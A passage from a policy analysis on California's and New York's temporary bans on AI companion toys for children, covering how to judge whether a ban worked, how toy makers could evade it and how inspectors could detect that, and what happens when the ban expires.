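Without an agreed test of whether the ban worked, supporters can cite the fall in sales as success and opponents can cite the growth of apps as failure. The legislature could avoid this by publishing its criteria before the results arrive. The percentages below are only examples, measured against an estimate, based on the comparison states, of what would have happened without the ban.

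| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges are at least 20% lower, and no toy passes a safety test | Renew the ban |
| Several toys pass the safety test | Replace the ban with a safety standard, however well it worked |
| Harmful exchanges are less than 5% lower, and no toy passes | Repeal the ban, or extend it to whatever children used instead |
| The reduction is in between, or the estimate is too uncertain | Renew once for two years and pay for better data |

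The safety test has to be demanding but possible to pass. To show with 95% confidence that a toy produces fewer than two harmful exchanges per 1,000 hours, testers would need about 1,500 hours of conversation with no harmful exchanges, which is feasible if software plays the part of the child.

A standard that no product can meet has the same effect as a ban. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if they were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He thought it might unintentionally lead to "a total ban". Maryland's bill would have required manufacturers to assess a toy's safety for children before selling it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*. That requirement is easier to meet, but its effectiveness depends on how honestly manufacturers assess their own toys.

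### Signs of failure

A maker can evade a toy ban by changing the label. Amazon left AI companions for adults on sale, so a bear labeled "for ages 3 and up" might return as a desk companion for adults. Dated copies of product listings would show the change, and customer reviews may show who actually uses the bear. Parents can turn off the Miko 3's chatbot completely, which is useful, but another maker could ship its toy with the chatbot off and tell parents how to turn it on. Inspectors should therefore test every setting.

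A company could also sell a silent bear, give away an app that makes it talk, and charge for extra voices. An inspector would not detect this arrangement from the bear's price, but would from app-store payment records or a technical check of which server the bear contacts.

Foreign sellers are harder to stop but fairly easy to detect, because an inspector can order toys to a California address and see what arrives. Asking parents where they bought a toy would help show how common these sales are. Rules for ordinary toys are already hard to enforce against foreign sellers. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) warns about unsafe and counterfeit toys bought online, among other concerns.

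In-house copies hardly matter for toys, but they could matter most under a general ban on AI sales. A company that builds its own copy makes no sale for a regulator to discover. Chip purchases, bills for rented computing and job advertisements for engineers who run models would be clues, though a company may have other reasons for any of them. A regulator would learn more by requiring companies to report on their internal systems and protecting employees who say a report is false.

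### When the time runs out

Senator Steve Padilla wanted California's pause to allow time for safety rules, but his law does not tell any agency to write them. SB 1119 may end up being the closest substitute, although it was not written for toys.

An earlier version of the New York State Senate's bill required a public report within four years. The amended bill drops this requirement and does not mention the interagency task force that, according to Senator Andrew Gounardes's office, will study the toys. The agencies can still do the study, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

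If nobody writes the rules, California's ban will lapse on 1 January 2031. Its supporters will have to pass a new law to prevent that, and opponents can let the ban lapse just by delaying that law. Congress similarly let the American assault weapons ban expire in 2004, even though the Justice Department had paid for an evaluation.

A temporary ban can also become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years and set up a commission to recommend a lasting policy. The commission could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed for a formal recommendation, and Congress kept extending the ban until making it permanent in 2016. The moratorium on commercial whaling was also supposed to be reviewed by 1990. Scientists developed a method for setting safe catches, which the International Whaling Commission accepted in 1994, but its members never agreed on how to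 inspect whalers, and the moratorium is still in force.

A drafter can plan for the end of a ban by counting back from its expiry date. If toy makers need a year to redesign and test their products, California needs a finished standard by January 2030. If an agency needs two years to write the standard, it has to start in January 2028, after only one Christmas under the ban. The evaluation will therefore have to supply early results while the agency is still writing the standard.

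The statute should name the agency, fund it and specify what happens if the standard is late. If the ban lapses, toy makers gain by obstructing the work. If it continues, an agency that dislikes the toys can take as long as it wants. The better default depends on which side can more easily delay the standard. For example, if the makers have test data that the agency needs, the ban should continue until they hand it over.
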